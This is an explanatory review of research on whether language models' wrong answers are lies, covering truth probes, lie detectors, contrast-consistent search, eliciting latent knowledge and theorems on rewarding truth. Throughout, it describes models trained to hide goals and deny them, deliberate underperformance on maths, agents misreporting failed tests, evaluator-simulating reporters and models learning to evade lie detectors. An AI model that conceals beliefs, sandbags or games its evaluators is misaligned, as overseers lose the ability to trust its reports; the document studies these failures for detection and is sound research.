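In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) treat errors made despite knowledge as "dishonest", borrowing the distinction between dishonest and untruthful answers from *Truthful AI*. In these errors, the model's answer contradicts information it can produce without learning anything new. As evidence that the models had this information, they adjusted the models' hidden states to favour right answers, which corrected up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge but less than 8% of those from ignorance.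 The models also made some of the errors despite knowledge with high certainty, so hesitation cannot explain all of them.

A practical argument supports the same view. A model that hides a fact on purpose, perhaps to seem less capable than it is, could give the same wrong answers to neutral questions as a model that cannot recall that fact. If testers excuse every failed recall, they may excuse deliberate concealment too.

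The argument against treating failed recall as misreport is that the model had nothing it could consult that contradicted its answer. If a model needs a hundred words of Wikipedia or long reasoning before it can name the bassist, the name may not have been available to guide a quick reply, and so would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. The filler experiment supports this, because repeating "Let me think." adds computation but no new facts or reason to be more honest.

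Ruscio and Thompson provide more direct evidence. They found questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, and copied a hidden state from the successful run into the failing one. The right first token then ranked first 56–89% of the time, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. The failing run evidently lacked some support for the right answer that the successful run had. Some of that support may have been weakly present, since decoders could find the right token in a minority of failures. But when the researchers strengthened the right token directly, decodable answers were no easier to recover than others, so the model does not seem to have been close to giving them.

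Instructions to be factual seem to work as changes of wording that happen to help or hinder recall, so their success may not mean that the models had been insincere. In the 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues, a request for factual answers also caused errors on known facts.

People make similar errors without lying. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and Information Access* gives the example of someone trying to think of an English word ending in "mt". Most people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but that knowledge does not help them search by last letters, so someone who says there is no such word has made an honest mistake.

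Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by an "access table", which lists the information it has available for each purpose. A model can have the bassist's name available for continuing an article but not for answering a question about the band. If honesty means matching the information available for answering, a failed recall is not a misreport. It is also misleading to ask whether the model "has" the fact without specifying the purpose.

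The case against calling a wrong answer a misreport is stronger for most failed recalls, but not when the right answer has already appeared in the model's reasoning. If a model concludes in its reasoning that the answer is Bobby Paterson but names someone else in its reply, it has recalled the answer and misreported it. Testers can also look for deliberate concealment by checking when recall fails. Ordinary failures should depend on how obscure the fact is and how the question is worded, while a model that conceals facts should fail more often when it has something to gain.

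### One hundred wrong answers

The choice of definition can change the measured amount of dishonesty several times over. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, with these invented causes:

- 25 come from ignorance.
- 30 are failed recalls that the model gets right if it reasons first.
- 30 are failed recalls that reasoning does not correct.
- 15 are misreports under pressure, on questions the model answers correctly once the pressure is gone. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise applies the word "lying" to questions whose answer the model knows.

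Suppose also that rewording the question produces the right answer at least once for 45 of the 60 failed recalls and, by luck, for 5 of the 25 cases of ignorance.

| The model believes... | Failed recalls counted | Ignorance counted | Misreports under pressure | Honesty failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what it consistently answers to neutral questions, without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| what it consistently answers to neutral questions, with reasoning | 30 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
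| any right answer that some rewording produces | 45 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| every fact it has encoded | 60 | 0 | 15 | 75 |

All 100 answers fail the standard of truth. The 30 errors that reasoning would have corrected are strong candidates for blame under the rule against negligent falsehoods in *Truthful AI*, because the system could feasibly have avoided them. The rule therefore makes it possible to hold a developer responsible for a model's poor recall without calling the model dishonest.

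MASK's method of finding beliefs is closest to the first row. The training-based test of belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues use could lead to the last row, even though that row may look too broad for anyone to adopt. Taken literally, the test might cover every obscure fact that a model can fill in when completing the fact's source article. The researchers had easier cases in mind, such as well-known facts and goals deliberately trained into a model.

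The definition also affects which improvements count as progress on honesty. Suppose a developer improves recall and corrects the 30 errors that reasoning could have fixed, while the model misreports under pressure as often as before. Honesty failures fall from 75 to 45 when counted by encoded facts, but stay at 15 when counted by neutral answers without reasoning. If the developer instead eliminates all misreports under pressure, the first count falls from 75 to 60 and the second falls from 15 to zero.

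Treating every encoded fact as a belief would also make larger models' errors seem more dishonest. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B had encoded 13% of the facts it did not know, while Gemma 3 27B had encoded 58% of those it did not know. Yet the larger model knew many more of the facts, and nothing in the test gave either model a reason to mislead.

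## Probes that are trained on truth and used to detect lies

Sorting wrong answers by questioning a model takes many prompts for each fact, and a model that was hiding something could answer all of them wrongly. A detector that reads the model's hidden states would depend less on its cooperation. Researchers usually build one by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then running it on what a model says. Such a probe detects lies only if the model's beliefs are true, or if the probe tracks those beliefs even where they are false.

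### The recipe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple version of the method. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, it works like this:

1. Collect statements and label them by the facts. The simplest set has 1,594 sentences about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the hidden state at the last token. The model has 32 layers, and each gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
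3. Fit a linear classifier to 70% of the statements, separately for each layer. Its score is σ(w·(h − μ)), where h is the hidden state, μ is the average state in the training examples and w holds the learned weights. A high score means "true".
4. Choose a threshold below which the probe calls a statement false.
5. Test the probe on the remaining statements, then on new kinds of material.

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers call it a truth direction because moving a state along it raises the score.

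Poulis and colleagues skip the fourth step because AUROC needs no threshold, but anyone using a detector has to choose one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set theirs so that a detector flags 1% of a model's replies to everyday instructions. They also repeated a well-known experiment from 2025 and found that its code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the method scores whole replies. Correcting this mistake lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

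### Labels about the world, questions about belief

The labels in the first step depend on whether the statements are true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that their "true" and "false" do not refer to a model's hidden beliefs. A tester who uses such a probe to catch lies wants to know what the model believes, so it matters whether the probe has learned to track truth or belief.

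| Case | Probe that tracks truth | Probe that tracks belief |
|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | Passes it | Passes it |
| Lie about something the model is right about | Flags it | Flags it |
| Honest mistake | Flags it | Passes it |
| True statement the model believes false | Passes it | Flags it |

The probes give different results only in the last two rows, where the model is wrong about the fact. Suppose researchers test probes on 1,000 statements, and the model is wrong about 50 of them (invented figures). A probe that followed the model's beliefs perfectly would agree with 950 of the labels, while one that followed the truth perfectly would agree with all 1,000. Researchers who chose the more accurate probe would get the worse lie detector. If they removed the 50 statements before testing, both probes would score 100%.

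Several tests of lie detectors exclude honest mistakes. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the public dataset Liars' Bench counts a reply as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and it answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. Cooney and colleagues keep only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This is sensible, because a false reply is good evidence of a lie only if the model knew the correct answer. But a detector can then pass the test without being tested on any honest mistakes.

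The omission would matter in practice. Of the 100 hypothetical wrong answers in the previous section, 15 were misreports under pressure. A perfect truth probe would flag all 100, including 85 honest errors, if we define the model's belief as the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions without reasoning.

A real probe can read only what the model has computed. If the model never learned a fact, its hidden states cannot reveal the fact, though they may show that the model is uncertain. The two kinds of probe should differ most when the model fails to recall a fact, because a decoder can sometimes find the right answer in the hidden states even though the model sincerely gives a different one. There is some evidence that when a model is mistaken, truth probes are mistaken too. When Slocum and colleagues used a persuasive prompt to convince a model of false claims, ordinary truth probes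 tended to classify those claims as true.

Neither kind of probe is designed to catch a statement that misleads without being false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably deceive this way. Such a statement can be honest by the definitions used here, so this limits the probes as detectors of deception but not as detectors of misreported beliefs.

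### An attempt to do without truth labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid truth labels because these would be missing or wrong for questions that people cannot judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes/no question, the researchers write out both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the hidden state for each version. From every "Yes" state they subtract the average "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two penalties:

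consistency = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first penalty makes the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, which the second penalty discourages.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
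| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same total, although their answers are opposite. The penalties can therefore sort questions into two groups but cannot determine which group means "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so that one choice still depended on the correct answers. They also outlined a way to choose without labels.

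Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method thus recovered information that was missing from the model's answers when the prompt was misleading.

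If the method had worked as hoped, it would have been better suited to measuring belief than a probe trained on labels, because its training doesn't push it to match the facts when the model is wrong. But the researchers judged it by how often it matched the facts.

The main objection is that many things besides knowledge are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, its consistency penalty is 0, because h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0. Its confidence penalty is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that tracks knowledge therefore cannot have lower penalties than one that tracks the letter k.

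The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They asked a language model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive or negative.

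The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so a model might reasonably have accepted her view, and a probe that predicted her view would then have been tracking the model's belief. The result with Alice is therefore less damaging than it looks, but this explanation doesn't apply to the random words. Contrast-consistent search also made much the same predictions as a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most, which suggests that the two penalties contributed little.

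Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes trained with or without labels fail to generalise in basic ways, and would be unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs. For example, a probe trained with labels can learn some other property that happens to accompany truth.

### Whether truth directions survive new material

In an early test, the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on labelled statements failed on negated statements. Even with the original statements and 550 labelled negations about companies added to the training data, the probes classified only 53–60% of negated scientific statements correctly.

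Later work suggests that the fault lies more in the probes than in the models. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, and these worked about as well as probes did on the original statements, so the models did contain the information. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, apparently because it had learned the form of the sentence. In the middle layers, the same training worked for both forms. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers.

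Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original in some layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so the main change came from asking for a judgement at all. The instruction sometimes helped probes, such as those trained on arithmetic and tested on facts about cities.

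The probes did worse on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. On equations with several operations, even probes trained on the same kind of equation did poorly. These models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and may not have computed whether the equations were correct. If they didn't, there was no belief to read, and the failure is little evidence about truth directions in models that do compute the answer.

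Rewording a statement can weaken the truth signal itself. Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated statements into French and Spanish, and trained a new probe on each version. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple true and false statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before rewording, and it fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the predictability of the translated text would suggest. Questions that the model answered correctly in their original form were no more robust than the rest. A low score on an oddly worded reply may therefore reflect the wording rather than a lie.

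Role-play tests whether a probe follows the model's beliefs or those of the character it is playing. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues released 8,916 replies from three models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). Each model answered the same questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant says by default. They dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so this test too leaves out honest mistakes.

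In the simplest comparison, the character's prompt always comes before the false reply, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true reply after the character's prompt. Another test used questions where the wrong answer satisfied a formatting instruction and the right answer violated it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe's training compared | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | Wrong answers that follow instructions |
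|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some under orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below 0.5 mean that a probe ranked the answers backwards. The first four probes, all based on earlier work, seem to have partly learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data. The researchers' own probe, listed last, was also trained on prompts that tell the model to give the wrong answer. Each answer was still labelled by the facts, so following instructions no longer predicts truth.

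That is strong evidence that varied training data can remove a misleading cue, but weaker evidence that the new probe detects belief, because the assistant's default belief was true on every question in the test. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect that other misleading cues remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for such cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

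### Steering a model along a truth direction

Researchers can use a truth direction to change a model as well as to read it. In a technique called steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength.

The probe cannot measure the effect of steering. Its score depends on w·h, and adding αw to h increases w·h by α(w·w), which is positive whenever α is. The score therefore rises even if the change has no effect on the rest of the network.

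The effect may depend on when researchers apply the push. Suppose a model has just read that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus, which is false. Pushing the state for that sentence towards "true" could lead the model to believe the false claim and order parts from BMW. Pushing the state while the model writes its own answer is meant to make the answer true, but it might instead lead the model to treat whatever it is writing as true.

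To find out whether steering changes a model's belief or only its report, researchers need evidence other than the model's answer. For example, an agent might report that all software tests passed although one failed, then admit the failure after steering. If it was already repairing the failed test before steering, it probably knew about the failure, and only the report changed. If it starts the repair only after steering, its belief may have changed too.

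Adjusting hidden states in *HACK*, as described in the previous section, corrected errors made despite knowledge more often than errors made from ignorance. The adjustment therefore seems to bring out information the model already has more than it adds new information. But a corrected answer alone doesn't show whether the model came to believe it. If the model still believed its original answer, the adjustment would have turned an honest mistake into a true but dishonest statement.

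### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Many results on lie detection come from models that a prompt has told to lie. The more worrying case is a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and denies it. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two in June 2026 using four detectors:

- a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning and reply and judges whether it is lying
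- a probe trained on statements that follow instructions to be honest or dishonest
- a probe that reads the hidden state at the model's yes/no answer to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

In the first experiment, 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters were told to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

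They then built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Some secretly assumed that the user was a woman, for example, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. All of them denied the behaviour when asked. To make each one, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected a model's replies under that prompt, and trained the model to give such replies without the prompt.

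The table compares detectors on these organisms and on the same base models when they are told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
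|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in performance comes from the threshold. The first probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply about three times in four, but at the threshold set in advance it was hardly better than guessing. A new threshold would recover some of the loss, but choosing one would require known lies from the model being tested.

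Training is not the only cause either. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to hide an assumption about the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated questions already performed close to chance. This kind of lie was hard to detect with them whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its later drop.

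When a model organism (a model trained to hide a belief) denies that belief, a lie detector that doesn't flag the denial has failed only if the model knows the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model trained to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. In some published failures of lie detectors, then, the detector may have been right that the model wasn't lying.

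For their own organisms, the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For instance, an organism that believed the user was a woman should use the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in such tasks 60% of the time in the older of two base models and 78% in the newer.

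The researchers acknowledge that this check is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they must already have some way of detecting the lie, so their tests can include only lies that at least one method reveals. They had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the lie, which helped the language model that reads the reasoning keep a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. The test would exclude a model that never wrote down its hidden belief, although a probe would be most useful for such a model.

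Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might still be useful alongside other evidence in an audit. But the detectors cannot support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

### One denial from two models

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results, including the AUROC of 0.995 for telling a lying denial from an honest one with the same structure. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 kinds of sources. About three quarters came from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" at the end. A model counts as honest if it has just lied and admits it, but not if it has told the truth and then denies having done so. A probe therefore cannot succeed just by detecting whether the first answer was false.

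Most of the labels depend on whether a reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. These labels are better than ones based on an encyclopedia, because a model has usually absorbed what it has just read. But the model's belief still matches the fact in the conversation in nearly every case, so the labels alone do not train a probe to track the model's belief when that belief is wrong.

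The 0.995 comes from the organism on which the probe did best, which the researchers had trained to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs. They also tested seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues. Across all eight, with the written reasoning removed, the median AUROC was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.63. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, with 94% for the Bird Labs organism and only 5% for the one that hides its ability at maths.

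The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" probe | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own honest and dishonest answers about the countries of famous cities | 163,016 conversations, nearly all written by other models |
| What the probe reads | One layer, at the answer to a follow-up question | Six layers, over the whole last exchange |
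| Main measure | Balanced accuracy at a threshold set in advance | AUROC |
| Median AUROC on the seven shared types of organism | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, though Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models and the later study used only the newer one. The two studies also used different questions, and the probe that scored 0.94 had access to the written reasoning. To find the source of the gain, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data. These reached median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading more of the network therefore explains nearly half of the gain if the comparison is with the best single layer, and all of it if the comparison is with the worst. The larger dataset and the remaining differences explain at most about 0.11. On the maths organism there was no gain (0.70 against about 0.74).

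A simple baseline matched the probe's median AUROC of 0.91. The researchers asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its probabilities of "No" and "Yes". So on these organisms, the output probabilities already contained much of the information that separates lies from honest denials, even when the model would have answered "Yes".

The identical denials are still better evidence about belief than tests on ordinary facts. "I have no such goal" is true of one model and false of another, so a probe cannot classify it from general knowledge and must use something specific to the model. Results from changing one line in the Bird Labs prompt support this. When the line marked the user as a business customer, the organism had the goal, and the probe caught 94% of its denials. When the line marked the user as a free customer, the organism did not have the goal, and the probe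 flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial.

The maths organism's denials may be honest mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when someone asks about its goal in a conversation that contains no maths, the organism may not believe that it has one. Its lies were also the hardest to detect with a tool that answers questions about hidden states. When the conversation included an example of the organism answering a maths question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If the example reminded the organism of what it does, then a probe that tracks belief was right to score low without it. But the researchers had kept only denials whose written reasoning showed knowledge of the goal, often in words such as "I am trained to underperform". So either the reasoning overstated what the model believed, or the probe missed a belief. Deciding between these explanations would require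 independent evidence of what the model believed. The earlier check was circular because it lacked such evidence.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. The probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Another language model judged which answers were false, so the labels don't distinguish lies from official claims that the tested model believed. The honest answers for each model also came from only 2 to 22 questions, so a probe might partly have been detecting the topic of the question rather than the honesty of the answer.

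A test with exam questions comes closer to separating belief from truth. A model's answer counted as its belief if the model gave it ten times out of ten, whether or not it was right. The model then got a hint meant to make it switch. For models with at least 9 billion parameters in one family, the best probe could tell almost perfectly whether the new answer matched the old one. But the hint was an answer key, which is also evidence, so some models may have really changed their beliefs. A better test would use only questions that the model consistently gets wrong, and replace the answer key with a reason to lie that carries no information about the answer. A probe that tracks belief should then flag the right answer as a lie, but not the model's usual wrong answer.

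## Rewarding true answers in order to get honest ones

To reward a model for saying what it believes, developers would first have to know what it believes, and they cannot yet learn this reliably from the probes in the previous section. Checking an answer against the facts is much easier. Developers could therefore reward true answers to questions they can check, and hope the model learns to report its beliefs on the questions they can't. This plan can fail because a model could earn the same rewards by learning to say what its evaluators will believe.

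### Two ways to answer questions about a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video would look good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, while the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

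If the system correctly predicts what the camera will show after the tampering, its calculations must represent the tampering somehow. This is better evidence of belief than a successful probe, because the system uses the information, as Herrmann and Levinstein require. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the system to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

The obvious approach is to add a second output, a "reporter", which shares the system's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. That training could produce either of two reporters:

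- **Direct translator:** it puts what the system has worked out into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- **Human simulator:** it works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

Both reporters give the right answers in the easy cases, so they score equally well in training. In the hard cases, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them. Extra cameras would make people harder to fool, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors to keep up with an AI that is looking for ways around them.

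They claim only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find, not that it would find the simulator. They look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails. In this case, they assume that the system and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, though they accept that real systems will be messier. Such a case can show that a proposal is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

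### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem by describing the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. M⋆ is the true model of the environment, and Mᴬ is the agent's model of it. When someone asks the agent about a variable Y, o is what the agent has observed and D is its answer.

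- **Truthful:** D = Y
- **Honest:** D = y, where Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) in Mᴬ for every other possible value ŷ

These match S = T and S = B, with the agent's belief defined as the value it finds most probable.

Rewarding truth can encourage honesty even in an agent that makes mistakes. Take the football referee from the first section, whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. Suppose the referee gets one point for each decision that a video review confirms as correct. Following the linesmen earns 0.99 points on average and contradicting them earns 0.01, so the referee does best by reporting an honest best guess. Scoring rules extend this idea to stated probabilities.

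But this argument is about the reward an agent expects, while training responds to the reward it gets. The other referee, who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, expects to gain by ignoring them but loses points instead. Training would push this referee to follow the linesmen. That might correct the false belief, or it might teach the referee to announce decisions without believing them. In the second case, rewarding truth would have produced dishonesty. The GPT-4.1 experiment by Li, Phuong and Tan suggests that this danger is real, because training the model on true replies that it apparently believed false did little to make it more honest later.

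The danger goes away if the agent's best guesses are always right, because its honest and truthful answers are then the same. Friedl and colleagues prove that this happens under two conditions.

The first condition is that, given the agent's observations, only one answer has any probability of being true in M⋆. No referee, however capable, meets this condition if the linesmen are sometimes wrong.

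The second condition is that the agent is capable enough. Let δ be a limit on how much expected reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, across a wide range of changes to its environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, in almost all environments of a suitable kind, the agent's model gets closer to the true one as δ shrinks. When the observations settle the question, this gives

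Pr(Y = true value | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ in Mᴬ

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so that value must be its best guess.

The argument for using truth as the training signal is good for questions with a definite answer that the agent can work out, such as whether a program contains a certain bug. It is weaker for forecasts and many medical judgements, where the evidence leaves real doubt. It also assumes that whoever gives the rewards knows the truth.

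### Checking code for an engineer

Friedl and colleagues then consider evaluators who can be wrong. In their example, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer's labels determine its reward. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's label and D the agent's answer:

reward = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge true. It is a broader version of the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

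Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 pieces of code and can tell exactly which are faulty. The table gives invented figures for the average reward of two policies under three kinds of engineer.

| Engineer's mistakes in training | Reward for reporting the truth | Reward for predicting the engineer's label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50, at random | 950 | 950 |
| 50, all on code with an overflow bug that the engineer never notices | 950 | 1,000 |

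Random mistakes do not favour the simulator, because the agent cannot predict them and the engineer's most likely label for any given piece of code is still the right one. But the agent can predict the mistake about the overflow bug, and it gains 50 points by repeating it. By the first negative theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all the situations it is trained on. An honest agent is not robustly capable, because it gives up those 50 points.

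The theorem counts a mistake as "learnable" only if the agent's best guess about the label differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer overlooked the overflow bug 40% of the time, "faulty" would still be the more likely label, so the honest answer would still earn more reward. On yes/no questions that the agent can answer with certainty, evaluators therefore only need to be right more than half the time on every kind of case that the agent can recognise.

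The second negative theorem covers the first row of the table, where the engineer makes no mistakes in training and both policies earn 1,000 points. If someone later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent will call it faulty and the simulator will call it correct. Training may produce the simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training and training does not select between agents that do equally well.

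Greater capability does not remove this risk, because an agent with a better model of the world is more likely to see the subtle flaw but also more likely to know that the engineer will miss it. Testers might not notice the problem either. An agent that simulates the evaluator gives the evaluator's answer with or without pressure, so a test like MASK could record that answer as the agent's belief and score the agent as honest. Behaviour that does not depend on the agent's answers would be better evidence, such as refusing to use code it has just called correct.

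Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honesty, but these do not solve the problem of making models honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. A deployed model usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce a model that stays honest without one.

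### What the theorems assume

| Assumption | In the code example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the developers use the same variables | Both mean the same thing by "faulty" | An honest answer may be undefined, because the question matches nothing in the agent's model |
| The agent is right about what it observes | It reads the code correctly | It can make honest mistakes even with a perfect model of the world |
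| The agent's answer affects nothing but its reward | The engineer labels the code without being swayed by the answer | The proofs for the positive theorem and for learnable mistakes no longer apply |
| Training is indifferent between equally capable agents | Only the reward could separate the honest agent from the simulator | Training may favour either agent |

Dropping the first assumption makes the problem harder. In the vault, a translator could turn positions in space into "in the robber's bag" because a simple rule links the two. There may be no such rule for an AI whose concepts differ greatly from ours. Friedl and colleagues leave this case to later work. Dropping the second assumption seems unlikely to help either, since it only adds another source of error.

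The third assumption often fails in practice, because many evaluators read a model's answer before they judge it, and a persuasive answer can change their opinion. The proof about learnable mistakes does not cover this case, but the incentive is probably worse, because the agent can cause the evaluator's mistakes as well as predict them.

The second negative theorem depends mostly on its fourth assumption, that training is indifferent between two agents. If one of them is dishonest, training clearly might produce it. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so the theorem shows only that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, not that a simulator is likely. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, perhaps because those solutions are simpler, but nobody has shown that this bias favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues tried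 several ways of making training favour the translator, and found a possible failure for each.

Developers could also end the indifference by basing the reward on something other than the answer, such as a probe's readings. However, *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that using a lie detector in training can lead a model either to become honest or to evade the detector.

### A separate reward for confessing

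OpenAI introduced another approach in 2025. After a model finishes a task, it writes a separate "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved, judges whether its answer achieved it, and mentions any doubts. Another model judges the confession only for honesty. A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

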